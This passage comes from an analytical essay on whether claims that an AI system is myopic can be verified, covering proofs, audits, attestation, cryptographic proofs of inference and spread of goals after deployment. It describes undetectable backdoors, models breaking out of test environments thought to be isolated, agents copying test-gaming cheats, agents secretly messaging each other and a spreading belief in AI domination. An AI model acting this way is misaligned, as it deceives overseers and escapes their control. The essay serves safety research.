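Some of the difficulty comes from the problem itself. In the problem called 3-SAT, one is given a logical formula of a standard form with many true-or-false variables and must decide whether any combination of values makes it true. One of the competition's benchmarks turns such formulas into small neural networks, so that an input satisfies certain conditions on the network's outputs only if it makes the formula true.

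Suppose a system ignores *z* unless the rest of its input makes a given formula true. It violates non-interference exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true. A verifier that gave the right answer for every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem, so exact verification is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can settle every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

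The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't rule out quick proofs for many useful networks, as the aircraft benchmark shows. It also assumes the verifier must always give an answer. Practical verifiers can stop without an answer, and a builder can choose a network for which they find one.

NP-hardness alone doesn't show that exact verification must take exponential time, in which each added variable multiplies the number of steps by some fixed factor. But even a method that was faster than exponential could be far too slow for large networks. For example, a method that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a problem with a million variables.

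No general method can determine whether an agent with unlimited memory will ever respond to later payoffs. Suppose an agent runs a program in its notes, a few steps at a time, and ignores later payoffs until the program finishes. To know whether it will ever respond to them, one has to know whether the program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Real computers have limited memory, so one could in principle find the answer for them by trying every state, but there are far too many to try. Turing's result rules out only a method that works for all agents, so a builder can still prove that a particular agent will never respond to later payoffs.

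A dishonest builder can also limit what outsiders are able to check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone could hide a trigger in a classifier. In one construction, an added component changes the output when the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can only query the model has no practical way of finding such an input. Anyone who could inspect the network might notice the extra component, but for certain simple kinds of model, a second construction hides the trigger even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

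Both constructions depend on cryptographic assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP, and the second doesn't cover language models. Still, a builder could in principle sell a system that ignored later payoffs in every test but responded to them when it received a signed message.

A proof of non-interference would rule out any trigger that makes the system respond to *z*, because a correct verifier can't prove a false property. If there were such a trigger, the verifier would run out of time without finding it. But this also happens with many harmless networks, so a failed attempt at a proof wouldn't show that the builder had planted a trigger.

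### What a competent policy reveals

One further theorem may seem to offer a direct test for myopia. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent's choices reveal how its environment works, provided that the agent is good at goals with several steps. They consider an agent that accepts instructions such as "reach the engine room, then raise the alarm". Let *n* be the largest number of steps in the goals it can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, defined so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. The error is at most

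√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if *P* is 0.5, *n* is 51 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent is half as likely to succeed as an optimal one, the limit rises to about 0.14.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be to open a stiff door on more than 30 of 50 attempts, and the other to open it on 30 or fewer. The goal the agent starts to pursue indicates which one it is more likely to achieve. Varying the threshold until the agent switches goals gives an estimate of how often the door opens.

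Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The method still recovered the environment fairly accurately, and its average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The result is the opposite for myopic agents, which Richens and colleagues define as agents that are optimal at goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues construct a myopic agent whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are, so nobody could learn anything about the environment from watching it. A myopic agent therefore doesn't need a model of the world.

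In this theorem, "myopic" describes what an agent is good at rather than what it cares about. An auditor who tries to recover a model of the world from a system's choices and fails therefore hasn't shown that the system's objectives are myopic. A system that cares about the distant future but plans badly may reveal very little, and so may a capable one that deliberately fails the auditor's tasks. Recovering an accurate model doesn't refute a claim of myopia either, for the same reason that good long-range forecasts don't.

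The theorem can't be used to identify a system's goal because it takes the goal as given. The auditor supplies each goal, watches what the agent does, and infers the environment from the goals and the agent's behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal instead, but it needs further assumptions about the agent's present rewards to show how far ahead the goal extends.

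## Why limits built into the architecture give weak assurance when outsiders cannot inspect them

Builders often support a claim of myopia by describing how a system runs or was trained, for example that it keeps no memory between calls, reads only a short text at a time, has no internet access, or was trained with γ = 0. Each of these limits rules something out, but none of them limits the system's objectives. Customers also usually have to take the builder's word that the limit exists.

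### No memory between calls

A call is one request to a model, in which the scaffold sends text and the model returns more. The model's activations normally disappear when the call ends, and its weights don't change. A model without memory therefore starts each call with only the information in its weights and in the text it receives, so it can't keep track of a plan from one call to the next.

Every call runs the same weights, so if the weights contain a long-range objective, every call has it, even when no memory carries over between calls. A man who loses his memory each night may still love his daughter and put money aside for her education every morning, not knowing that he did the same the day before. His amnesia makes him bad at managing her savings, but it doesn't stop him from caring about her future.

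The coding assistant from earlier sections can show this in numbers. Suppose that writing notes loses it *c* points on the current task and brings later copies a benefit *b*. It writes them when

*wb* > *c*

where *w* is the weight it gives to later payoffs. Memory changes *b*, because notes are worth more if later copies can find them, but it doesn't change *w*. Say *w* is 0.1 and *c* is 2. With a shared folder, the notes might bring later copies 100 points, which count as 10 to the assistant, so it writes them. Without the folder, few notes reach anyone, the benefit falls to 5 points, and these count as only 0.5. The assistant now spends all its time on the current task, and a tester might take it for a myopic system. If a customer adds a folder next month, the same weights will start writing notes.

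Statelessness limits how copies of a system can coordinate, but it doesn't prevent coordination or constrain the copies' objectives. Two friends who lose each other in a foreign city without their phones may both think of going to the main station. Similarly, copies working on different parts of a company's software could all pick the same obvious place to leave a weakness, because each can work out what the others would choose.

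Information from earlier calls can also return from outside the model. An agent that edits files can leave a comment for the next call to read, and many scaffolds keep notes on purpose. A user may paste yesterday's answer into today's conversation. Providers also cache earlier results to save computing power, and if a provider sends a cached answer to a new customer, text from one call has reached another. *NANOZK* (Wang, 2026) lists cached responses among the substitutions that paying users can't detect.

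### Short context, no internet access and γ = 0

A model's context is the text it can take into account at once. A model with a short context can't compare a hundred documents or read the full history of a large project, but the length of a text has little to do with how far ahead an objective reaches. For example, "Make sure that this model is still in use in 2040" is eleven words long. Scaffolds also get around a short context by summarising earlier text and adding the summary to the next call, so a model that reads twenty pages at a time can work on one project for months.

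A system without internet access can't contact other computers directly, but it can still affect them through people. If the system writes code and a programmer copies it to a server, the code gets whatever access the server has. Disconnecting a system also doesn't remove any objectives it has about the outside world.

Training with γ = 0 describes the system's past and doesn't specify how long a step is. A developer could treat a two-week project as one step and score it at the end, so that training rewards two weeks of planning. A claim about γ also leaves out other influences on the finished system, such as the human writing it first learned to imitate, an overseer's approval (as in MONA), and selection between versions, which made some of Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperate with their later selves. The finished weights don't record γ, so even an outsider who has them can't check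 what it was.

### Two links in the argument

An outsider can conclude from the words "no memory" that a system has a local objective only if the deployed system really lacks memory and a system without memory is likely to have a local objective.

The first link depends on how often developers would say the same thing about a system that did have memory. Suppose they assert "no memory" for 95% of the systems where it is true and for 80% of those where it is false. These figures are only illustrative. Few of the false assertions need be lies, since the documentation may be out of date, or the developer may mean the model and not the scaffold. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that the limit holds should then be

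0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

or 54% confident. Now suppose that an inspector checks the system, using a method that passes 95% of systems with the limit and 5% of those without it. After a pass, the outsider's confidence should be 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. The inspection is no better than the assertion at recognising systems that have the limit. It is worth more because systems without the limit rarely pass.

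For the second link, suppose, again for illustration, that 50% of systems with the limit have local objectives, compared with 40% of systems without it. The table shows how confident the outsider should be about both.

| Evidence about the limit | Confidence that the limit holds | Confidence that the objective is local |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| The developer's assertion | 54% | 45.4% |
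| A passed inspection | 95% | 49.5% |
| Complete certainty | 100% | 50% |

Even certainty about the limit adds only five percentage points to the outsider's confidence about the objective, because the second link, from the limit to the objective, is so weak. For memory, the figures of 50% and 40% may overstate the difference. If a developer switches off a scaffold's memory after training, the weights don't change, and neither does any objective in them.

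A limit that was also present during training could have a larger effect, but not always the one the developer wants. Training can correct a system's concern for other copies of itself only if helping them sometimes reduces the system's reward. Isolating every training episode from the others removes those occasions, so training cannot correct the concern.

### Test environments that were not isolated

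Even the people who run a system can be wrong about its limits. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The prompts described the test environments as simulations with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The environments belonged to an outside company, Irregular, and neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

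The review was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic found more runs that had had internet access. One was a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious as these four.

Anthropic and Irregular had far more access than any customer and wanted the isolation to be real, but what they told the models about it was still false. A customer who reads "no internet access" in a product's documentation is relying on the same kind of statement. Asking the model wouldn't settle whether the statement is true, because the model may only repeat its prompt.

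According to Anthropic, checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped to reveal the problem. Someone with access to the machine can do part of this with a short program that tries to reach an outside address. If the program gets through, the machine is not isolated, but a failure shows only that the routes it tried didn't work.

Isolation can also be real at first and then fail. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had announced that some OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. This third kind of case doesn't count against isolation.

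The false statements about isolation undermined only the first step of the argument. Anthropic found no evidence that the models in its four incidents had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so their objectives may well have been local even though their environments were not.

### How much access auditors get

Black-box access means that an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues also argued for white-box access to the weights and activations, and for what they called outside-the-box access to things like code, documentation, training data and deployment details.

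To check architectural limits, auditors mostly need outside-the-box access, which covers material such as code and training records. With black-box access, an auditor can mention an odd fact in one call and ask about it in the next. If the system answers correctly, it has some kind of memory. If it doesn't, it may still be storing other facts, or using its memory only for certain customers. The weights and the files that come with them show how much text the model can read at once, but not whether the scaffold saves notes. An auditor needs the scaffold's code to check that, and the training records to check the discount factor γ. Access to the weights is more useful for finding the objective itself, although, as described earlier, it helped auditors find hidden objectives only in some cases.

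Some companies have since given evaluators much more access than a customer gets. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw written reasoning. Other reviews have involved much less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote, though it made no redactions.

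In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, shows what outsiders then got to read. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

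METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The assessment was about the speed of AI research, but an audit of a claim of myopia would probably meet the same obstacle. Auditors would need to know how long the incentivised episode was, how the company scored each action and how it chose between versions. Anthropic cites training information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. METR might be allowed to see such records, while a regulator or a customer would see only METR's conclusion. That conclusion would be better evidence than the company's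 own claim, because METR has less reason to be generous and would have seen the records itself, but everyone else would still have to trust METR.

### Checking which model answers

An audit is of little use to customers who get a different system from the one the auditor examined. A provider might switch to a cheaper model, store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, or route some requests elsewhere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds the possibility that an attacker tampers with the replies.

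A tester can look for a substitution statistically by sending the same prompts many times to the provider's interface and to a trusted copy of the model, then comparing how often each answer comes back. Suppose the trusted copy answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the served model 50% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers from each, it is about 2.2 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Using many different prompts makes the test more sensitive.

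Wang considers substitution undetectable for users of proprietary models, which is about right for a single customer. But anyone can run the statistical test on an open-weight model, and an evaluator could save answers from an approved version of a closed model and compare them with later ones. However, a change in the provider's hidden instructions can shift the answers even when the weights are the same, and identical answers to isolated questions don't rule out a scaffold that stores information during longer jobs.

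Hardware attestation also covers the software around the model. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a machine starts, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the loaded software and signs it with the key. A customer who checks the signature knows that a genuine chip loaded software with that fingerprint. The customer can learn whether the software keeps any memory only if somebody has read the code and published the matching fingerprint.

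The method also relies on the chip's owner being unable to access the key or tamper with the chip, and the owner is often the provider whose claim is in doubt. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, noze's review of published results, notes that NVIDIA does not claim to protect against sophisticated physical attacks and that Anthropic called its own 2025 scheme "just a sketch".

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

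A cryptographic proof of inference lets customers check that a reply came from particular weights without trusting the provider's hardware. The provider publishes a commitment, a piece of data calculated from the weights that ties the provider to them without revealing them. For each request, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights produced the reply from the customer's input, and the customer's computer checks the proof. If an auditor has examined the model and confirmed that it matches the commitment, customers can tell that their replies come from that model.

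Until recently, such proofs took far too much computing power for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) still described them as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. One preprint reviewed by noze reports 150 seconds per token on a single processor core for a model with 8 billion parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster proofs for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3.

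In November 2026, Anthropic and its academic and industry partners released FlashProve, a prototype they had tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a high-end AI chip. The systems in the table ran on different hardware, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

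| Proof system | Model | Tokens proved per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint reviewed by noze | Llama-3 8B | 0.4 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 174 |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | about 6,600 |

FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and then lasts for roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer's computer takes about 17 to 21 seconds to check it. The provider has to do more computation than the customer, since proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

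A provider could reduce the computation needed for proofs by proving only a random sample of its replies. It would have to commit to every reply before learning which ones the checker wanted proved. If it had used another model for 1% of its replies, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the provider's GPU time.

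Proofs of inference could also help check that a system has no memory, though people mostly discuss them as a way to identify the model. If a proof covers the entire input, and the input is only what the customer typed, no stored text from earlier calls can have influenced the reply. The proof would also have to cover the random choice of each token, or the provider could steer it. The check fails if the provider keeps part of the input secret, as many do with their instructions to the model, because that part could contain text from earlier calls. An agent's calls also include the contents of files and web pages, and a proof that the model read a file doesn't show who wrote it.

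FlashProve's developers used Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is sound, meaning roughly that a false claim won't pass. But Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code all match. A person still has to read the Lean statements to check whether they express the paper's intended claims.

### Proofs about training and about the scaffold

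To check a claim about γ, an outsider needs evidence of how the system was trained. A builder could commit to its training data, its code and a series of saved versions of the network. An auditor would then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether each saved version leads to the next. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different weights. Unless the builder has used software that always adds in the same order, the auditor has to tell these rounding differences from a small deliberate change.

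A cryptographic proof would let the builder keep the data secret, but such proofs have so far covered inference or light finetuning, not the full training of a leading model. Even a perfect proof of training could leave out selection between versions, because a builder could train a hundred models, release the one it liked best, and prove only how it trained that one. To detect this, the auditor would need a record of every run.

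The scaffold is easier to verify because it is ordinary software. "Nothing saved during one call affects a later call" is a form of non-interference, the property from the previous section. Proving it for a few thousand lines that a person wrote in a normal programming language is much more realistic than proving anything similar about billions of weights. The obstacle used to be the labour involved; verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

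AI has made such proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because, even if a model invents nonsense, a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. For example, the proofs for one library show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

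That example also shows how narrow a proved statement can be. It covers one kind of failure, in programs that do one thing at a time, up to a certain input size. A proof that a scaffold keeps no memory would have to list every place where the scaffold can write, including logs, caches and the customer's own files. If the list omitted the logs, the proof could be valid and the system could still pass information through them. The provider would also need attestation to show that it runs the code the proof covers.

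These methods are worth combining. An auditor reads the scaffold's code and checks the proof about it, attestation shows that the provider's machines loaded that code, and proofs of inference show that the replies came from the committed weights. Together, they could make an outsider nearly as sure as the builder that the system has no memory. They would not strengthen the second link, from having no memory to having a local objective.

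### What an inspected limit is worth

Defenders of these limits can accept all this and reply that they don't need to know the system's objectives. A system with long-term objectives but no memory, no internet access and only a few minutes to work has little opportunity to pursue them. If an inspector has confirmed the limits, users are safer whatever the objectives are.

The reply is a good one, and it is stronger when behavioural tests accompany the inspection. Suppose tests have shown that *w* is below 0.001 for benefits to later copies. That is not very reassuring if the system could bring later copies 100,000 points, because it might count those as up to 100 points. But if inspected limits mean that nothing it does in one call can bring later copies more than 50 points, it will count the benefit as less than 0.05 points and won't give up more than that on its present task. This conclusion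 requires both the tests, which put an upper bound on how much the system cares about later copies, and the inspection, which puts one on how much it can benefit them.

The system may still do things that don't detract from its present task. If a million calls each leave a small, harmless-looking trace in customers' code, the total effect could be large even though no single call exceeds the limit. The inspector would have to consider all the copies together, including what they could achieve by independently making the same choice.

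A builder who relies on this argument should also claim only that the system can do very little about what happens after the task, not that it doesn't care what happens. An inspector could confirm the first claim, but not the second, from the scaffold, the network connections and the permissions. The weaker claim also stops being true at a clear point, when a customer gives the system a shared folder.

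## Whether a local system stays local in use

Even a good check before release covers only the system as it was then. The result can stop being true once customers are using the system, because its motives may change or somebody may combine it with other parts so that the whole pursues a longer-range objective than any part does alone.

### How a long-range goal could arise after release

In his May 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Mallen calls a change of motives during use "instability". He imagines a fleet of fitness-seekers that really are short-sighted at release, but then one instance adopts an ambitious long-term goal and passes it on to others.

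The goal could start in several ways. A very large task might give an instance a reason to seek large effects on the world. An instance that has hidden a mistake may have to hide the cover-up too, so it has more and more to lose from discovery. A reward-seeker might notice that nobody is computing its reward any more, and if it reflected on what to pursue instead, it could settle on almost anything.

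The goal might also arise by pure chance, which is much more likely in use than in testing because there are so many more tasks. Suppose one task in a million sets off such a change. Testers who run 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers run a million tasks a day, the chance that it happens at least once on the first day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Mallen thinks that long-term goals will tend to spread among instances at the expense of short-sighted ones. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more instances working on it, so an instance that has one will have an incentive to recruit others. An instance that aims only for reward on its current task gains nothing by giving others the same aim. An instance with a long-term goal could spread it through memory files, workplace chat channels, shared code or further training on its outputs.

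Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such spread is the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to end up consistently working against their developers, though still quite unlikely with the models of May 2026. A system that acquires such a goal during deployment doesn't have to hide it through training and testing, because it doesn't have the goal yet, so even a perfect test or probe at that stage would miss it. A proof of non-interference would still apply after a new memory file was added if the proof's range of inputs included that file, but it wouldn't apply after further training.

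Of the five companies whose reports Redwood Research discusses, only Anthropic had considered this risk for a particular model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's main reassurance was that the model wasn't good enough at long, stealthy plans. Redwood Research largely agrees but expects that to change soon.

### Why a myopic system may not resist becoming less myopic

An on-episode reward-seeker can stop being local through a small change in its objective. If it starts to care about the reward of every copy instead of only this instance's, it becomes a beyond-episode reward-seeker. The two objectives are so similar that training might easily turn the wider one into the narrower one, and the same similarity could help the narrower one widen after release.

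A far-sighted system has a reason to protect its goals, because it expects the future to go worse by its own standards if they change. An on-episode reward-seeker doesn't care what it will want in the next episode, so it would resist a change only if the change reduced its reward in the current episode, which a small change may not do.

Suppose the coding assistant can give up 2 points on its current task to write notes for later copies. If *w*, the weight it gives to later payoffs, drifts from 0 to 0.01, it will write the notes only when they bring later copies more than 200 points. Such chances may be rare, so its scores on current tasks hardly change, and neither the assistant nor its operator has much reason to oppose the drift. If *w* then drifts to 0.1, the assistant will write the notes whenever they bring later copies more than 20 points.

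Notes from other copies could encourage the drift, for example by describing all the copies as one agent. Further training could counteract the drift if helping other copies reduces an instance's reward, as in the cases described earlier. Which effect is stronger is an open empirical question and probably depends on how the developer runs the system.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments provide good evidence that behaviour can spread between AI agents without any change to their weights. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly instances of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, so an honest agent had to fail the faulty test or report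 it.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Among those whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The models differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

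Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading to other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and that the record also shows them a method that passes.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, with a single planted cheater and silent honest agents, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. No agent cheated on the other problem used in the networks.

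These results bear on myopia only by analogy. Every cheat helped the agent pass its own current task, so a myopic agent would have had the same reason to copy it. The agents copied a way of doing the task, and the experiments didn't measure whether any agent's objective had changed. They do show that testing one instance alone can be a very poor guide to how the same weights behave in a team.

The influence also faded when the conversation ended. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively.

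### Goals that spread between agents

Notes may have more effect when their author is trying to persuade. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas and goals that spread because the agents that adopt them pass them on. In one set of experiments, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them could only send messages. The researchers gave that agent a prompt containing a belief and an urge to spread it. Another model had refined the prompt over several generations to make it more contagious. The researchers counted any other agent as infected if its memory file clearly promoted the belief at the end.

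A belief that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless beliefs spread more widely. For example, a team of Haiku agents set up a project to preserve whale sounds. A brief warning in the agents' instructions prevented nearly all of this spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider the present risk real but limited.

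Telling future agents to care about whales is closer to a change of horizon than copying a cheat is, because an assistant whose objective ends with its coding task has no reason to do it. But the agents may have been playing a role. A tester could check whether their objectives had changed by offering them a choice between earning points now and leaving notes for later copies, both before and after the messages arrived.

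Some evidence of concern for other agents comes from outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated had worked out how to exchange messages, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Some of them believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have been giving up little. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises another study, which found that recent models care about raising their peer agents' scores, something an on-episode reward-seeker would not care about.

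How far a goal spreads depends on the links between instances as well as on the model. Suppose 20 other instances read each instance's notes, and 4% of readers adopt a goal they find there. Each instance with the goal then passes it to 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 others on average. Counting the first, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 instances, and the spread dies out. If the operator keeps the same weights but connects more instances, so that 40 read each set of notes, the average rises to 1.6 and the goal may keep spreading until few instances remain without it.

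### A far-sighted whole made of short-sighted parts

A system can also become far-sighted without the model's motives changing. For example, a company might email its customers every week. A model writes several drafts, aiming in each call only to maximize that week's sales. An orchestrator, the part of the scaffold that assigns work and decides which results to use, then picks the draft with the best forecast for the whole year.

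| Draft | Sales this week | Effect on later sales this year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep discount | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Ordinary reminder | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Free guide | 7 | +15 | 22 |

The discount is best for this week, but the orchestrator sends the guide, giving up 3 sales now for 20 more later. A tester who treated the whole product as one agent would conclude that its *w* was above 3/20 (0.15), even though *w* is 0 in every call to the model.

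The orchestrator may be a few lines of ordinary code attached to a sales forecast. The model only has to produce drafts that vary; it doesn't have to plan. If the drafts' effects on the year's sales follow a bell curve and the forecast is accurate, the best of 10 drafts will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If the effects are independent and additive, choosing the best of 10 every week for 50 weeks produces a total gain of about 77 standard deviations. Without selection, chance would typically move the total by only about 7.

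If the company later trains the model on the drafts the orchestrator chose, the training will favour outputs for their effects over a year. The incentivised episode will then be a year long, however short it was originally. An inspector who read only the new scaffold's code could miss this, especially if the company had removed the orchestrator because the model no longer needed it. Selection by an outer process caused a similar problem in the population-based training experiments described earlier.

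Dividing work into short-sighted parts can also be a precaution. Mallen suggests in the Redwood Research essay that companies could split an ambitious job among many sub-agents, each with a small task and budget. A reward-seeker that thinks its episode is small has less reason to seize control of anything large. The sub-agents would collaborate less well, and something else would have to supply the long-range plan. The builder could then truthfully call each sub-agent local, but not the whole system.

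### Chaining short forecasts into a long one

Recursive forecasting builds a far-sighted whole from short-sighted parts on purpose. Arun proposes it as a remedy for the fictional model Requiem, which made good forecasts only when training could check them within about a month. To get a forecast in August of an election on 7 November, the developers would proceed as follows:

1. On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say on 7 September about its October forecast.
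2. On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast. The developers reward the August answer for being close to this one.
3. On 7 October, it forecasts the election, and the developers use that forecast to score the September answer.
4. On 7 November, the result determines the reward for the October forecast.

The model never waits more than about a month for its reward. Suppose that in August it expects the September polls to move its forecast of a candidate's chances to either 70% or 50%, with equal probability. If its reward falls with the square of the difference between its August and September forecasts, its best answer in August is 60%, which is also its honest estimate of the candidate's chances in November. Predicting each later forecast well therefore amounts to predicting the election.

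The method resembles temporal difference learning, a standard kind of reinforcement learning that updates the estimated value V of a situation *s* towards the estimate for the next situation s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α sets the size of each update. In the election example, there is no reward *r* from the real world before the end, and γ is 1. A builder could therefore truthfully say that the model's objective covers only one month and that the chain doesn't discount the future.

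Errors can build up along the chain. If a model makes every forecast 2 percentage points too optimistic and expects its later forecasts to have the same bias, its October answer is 2 points too high, its September answer 4 and its August answer 6. Training should reduce this bias, because the bias makes each answer too high as a prediction of the next one. The model also has to expect the developers to do what they said they would, and the final reward has to come from a reliable record of what happened. If a forecast can affect the election, the model may give a self-fulfilling one.

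Arun warns against using such forecasts as a training target for another system, which might learn to tamper with the measurements. Even without more training, an orchestrator that chose actions by these forecasts would make the whole system pursue outcomes in November, although the forecaster's objective covered only the next month.

### Can a myopic system do far-sighted work safely?

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Open Problems with Myopia*, goes further and argues that a single myopic system could safely do the work of a far-sighted one by imitating it. Its objective would be to match a trusted process's output as closely as possible. One candidate is an imaginary process in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Running that process would be far too slow, but a capable model might predict its answer. The model would reason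 about distant consequences because the trusted process does, but it wouldn't choose its answer to bring any of them about. Hubinger thinks it would have no reason to deceive anyone unless the process it imitated was deceptive.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the work a system does is what matters, whatever its parts look like inside. His example is designing a tiny machine whose actions have to fit together over hours and days. He endorsed another critic's summary of his view as a kind of conservation law, which says that if a system's plans reliably achieve chosen far-off results, something in the system must have reasoned about those results. He also doubts that anyone could make copies of people accurate enough to do vast amounts of work safely.

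Hubinger accepts that a useful myopic system would have to understand long-range planning fully. He and his critics disagree about whether it could have that ability without also having long-range goals. The critics think this would be very unnatural, because the system's machinery for planning towards distant results could be used for some other goal. One of them asks why a model trained to imitate a far-sighted process wouldn't adopt that process's goals, which might be easier to learn than the idea of imitation. Hubinger agrees that training on imitation alone would probably fail. He claims only that safe imitators could exist, and he relies on further steps to produce one.

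Hubinger seems right that the idea is coherent, since predicting what a planner would say is a different objective from wanting the plan to succeed. But a builder who claims to have made such a system needs evidence that training produced it, and the critics' argument gives an outsider good reason to doubt that it did. Behaviour won't settle the matter, because if the trusted process would give up a little now for a large gain next year, a perfect imitator will recommend the same and look patient in every test of its choices.

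The dispute also matters less to people affected by the results. Customers who carry out the imitator's five-year plan are using a far-sighted system, even if the imitator cares only about matching the trusted process's answer. A claim that the imitator is myopic may help them judge its motives for deception, but the plan can still have effects years later.

### What the claim should cover and when it lapses

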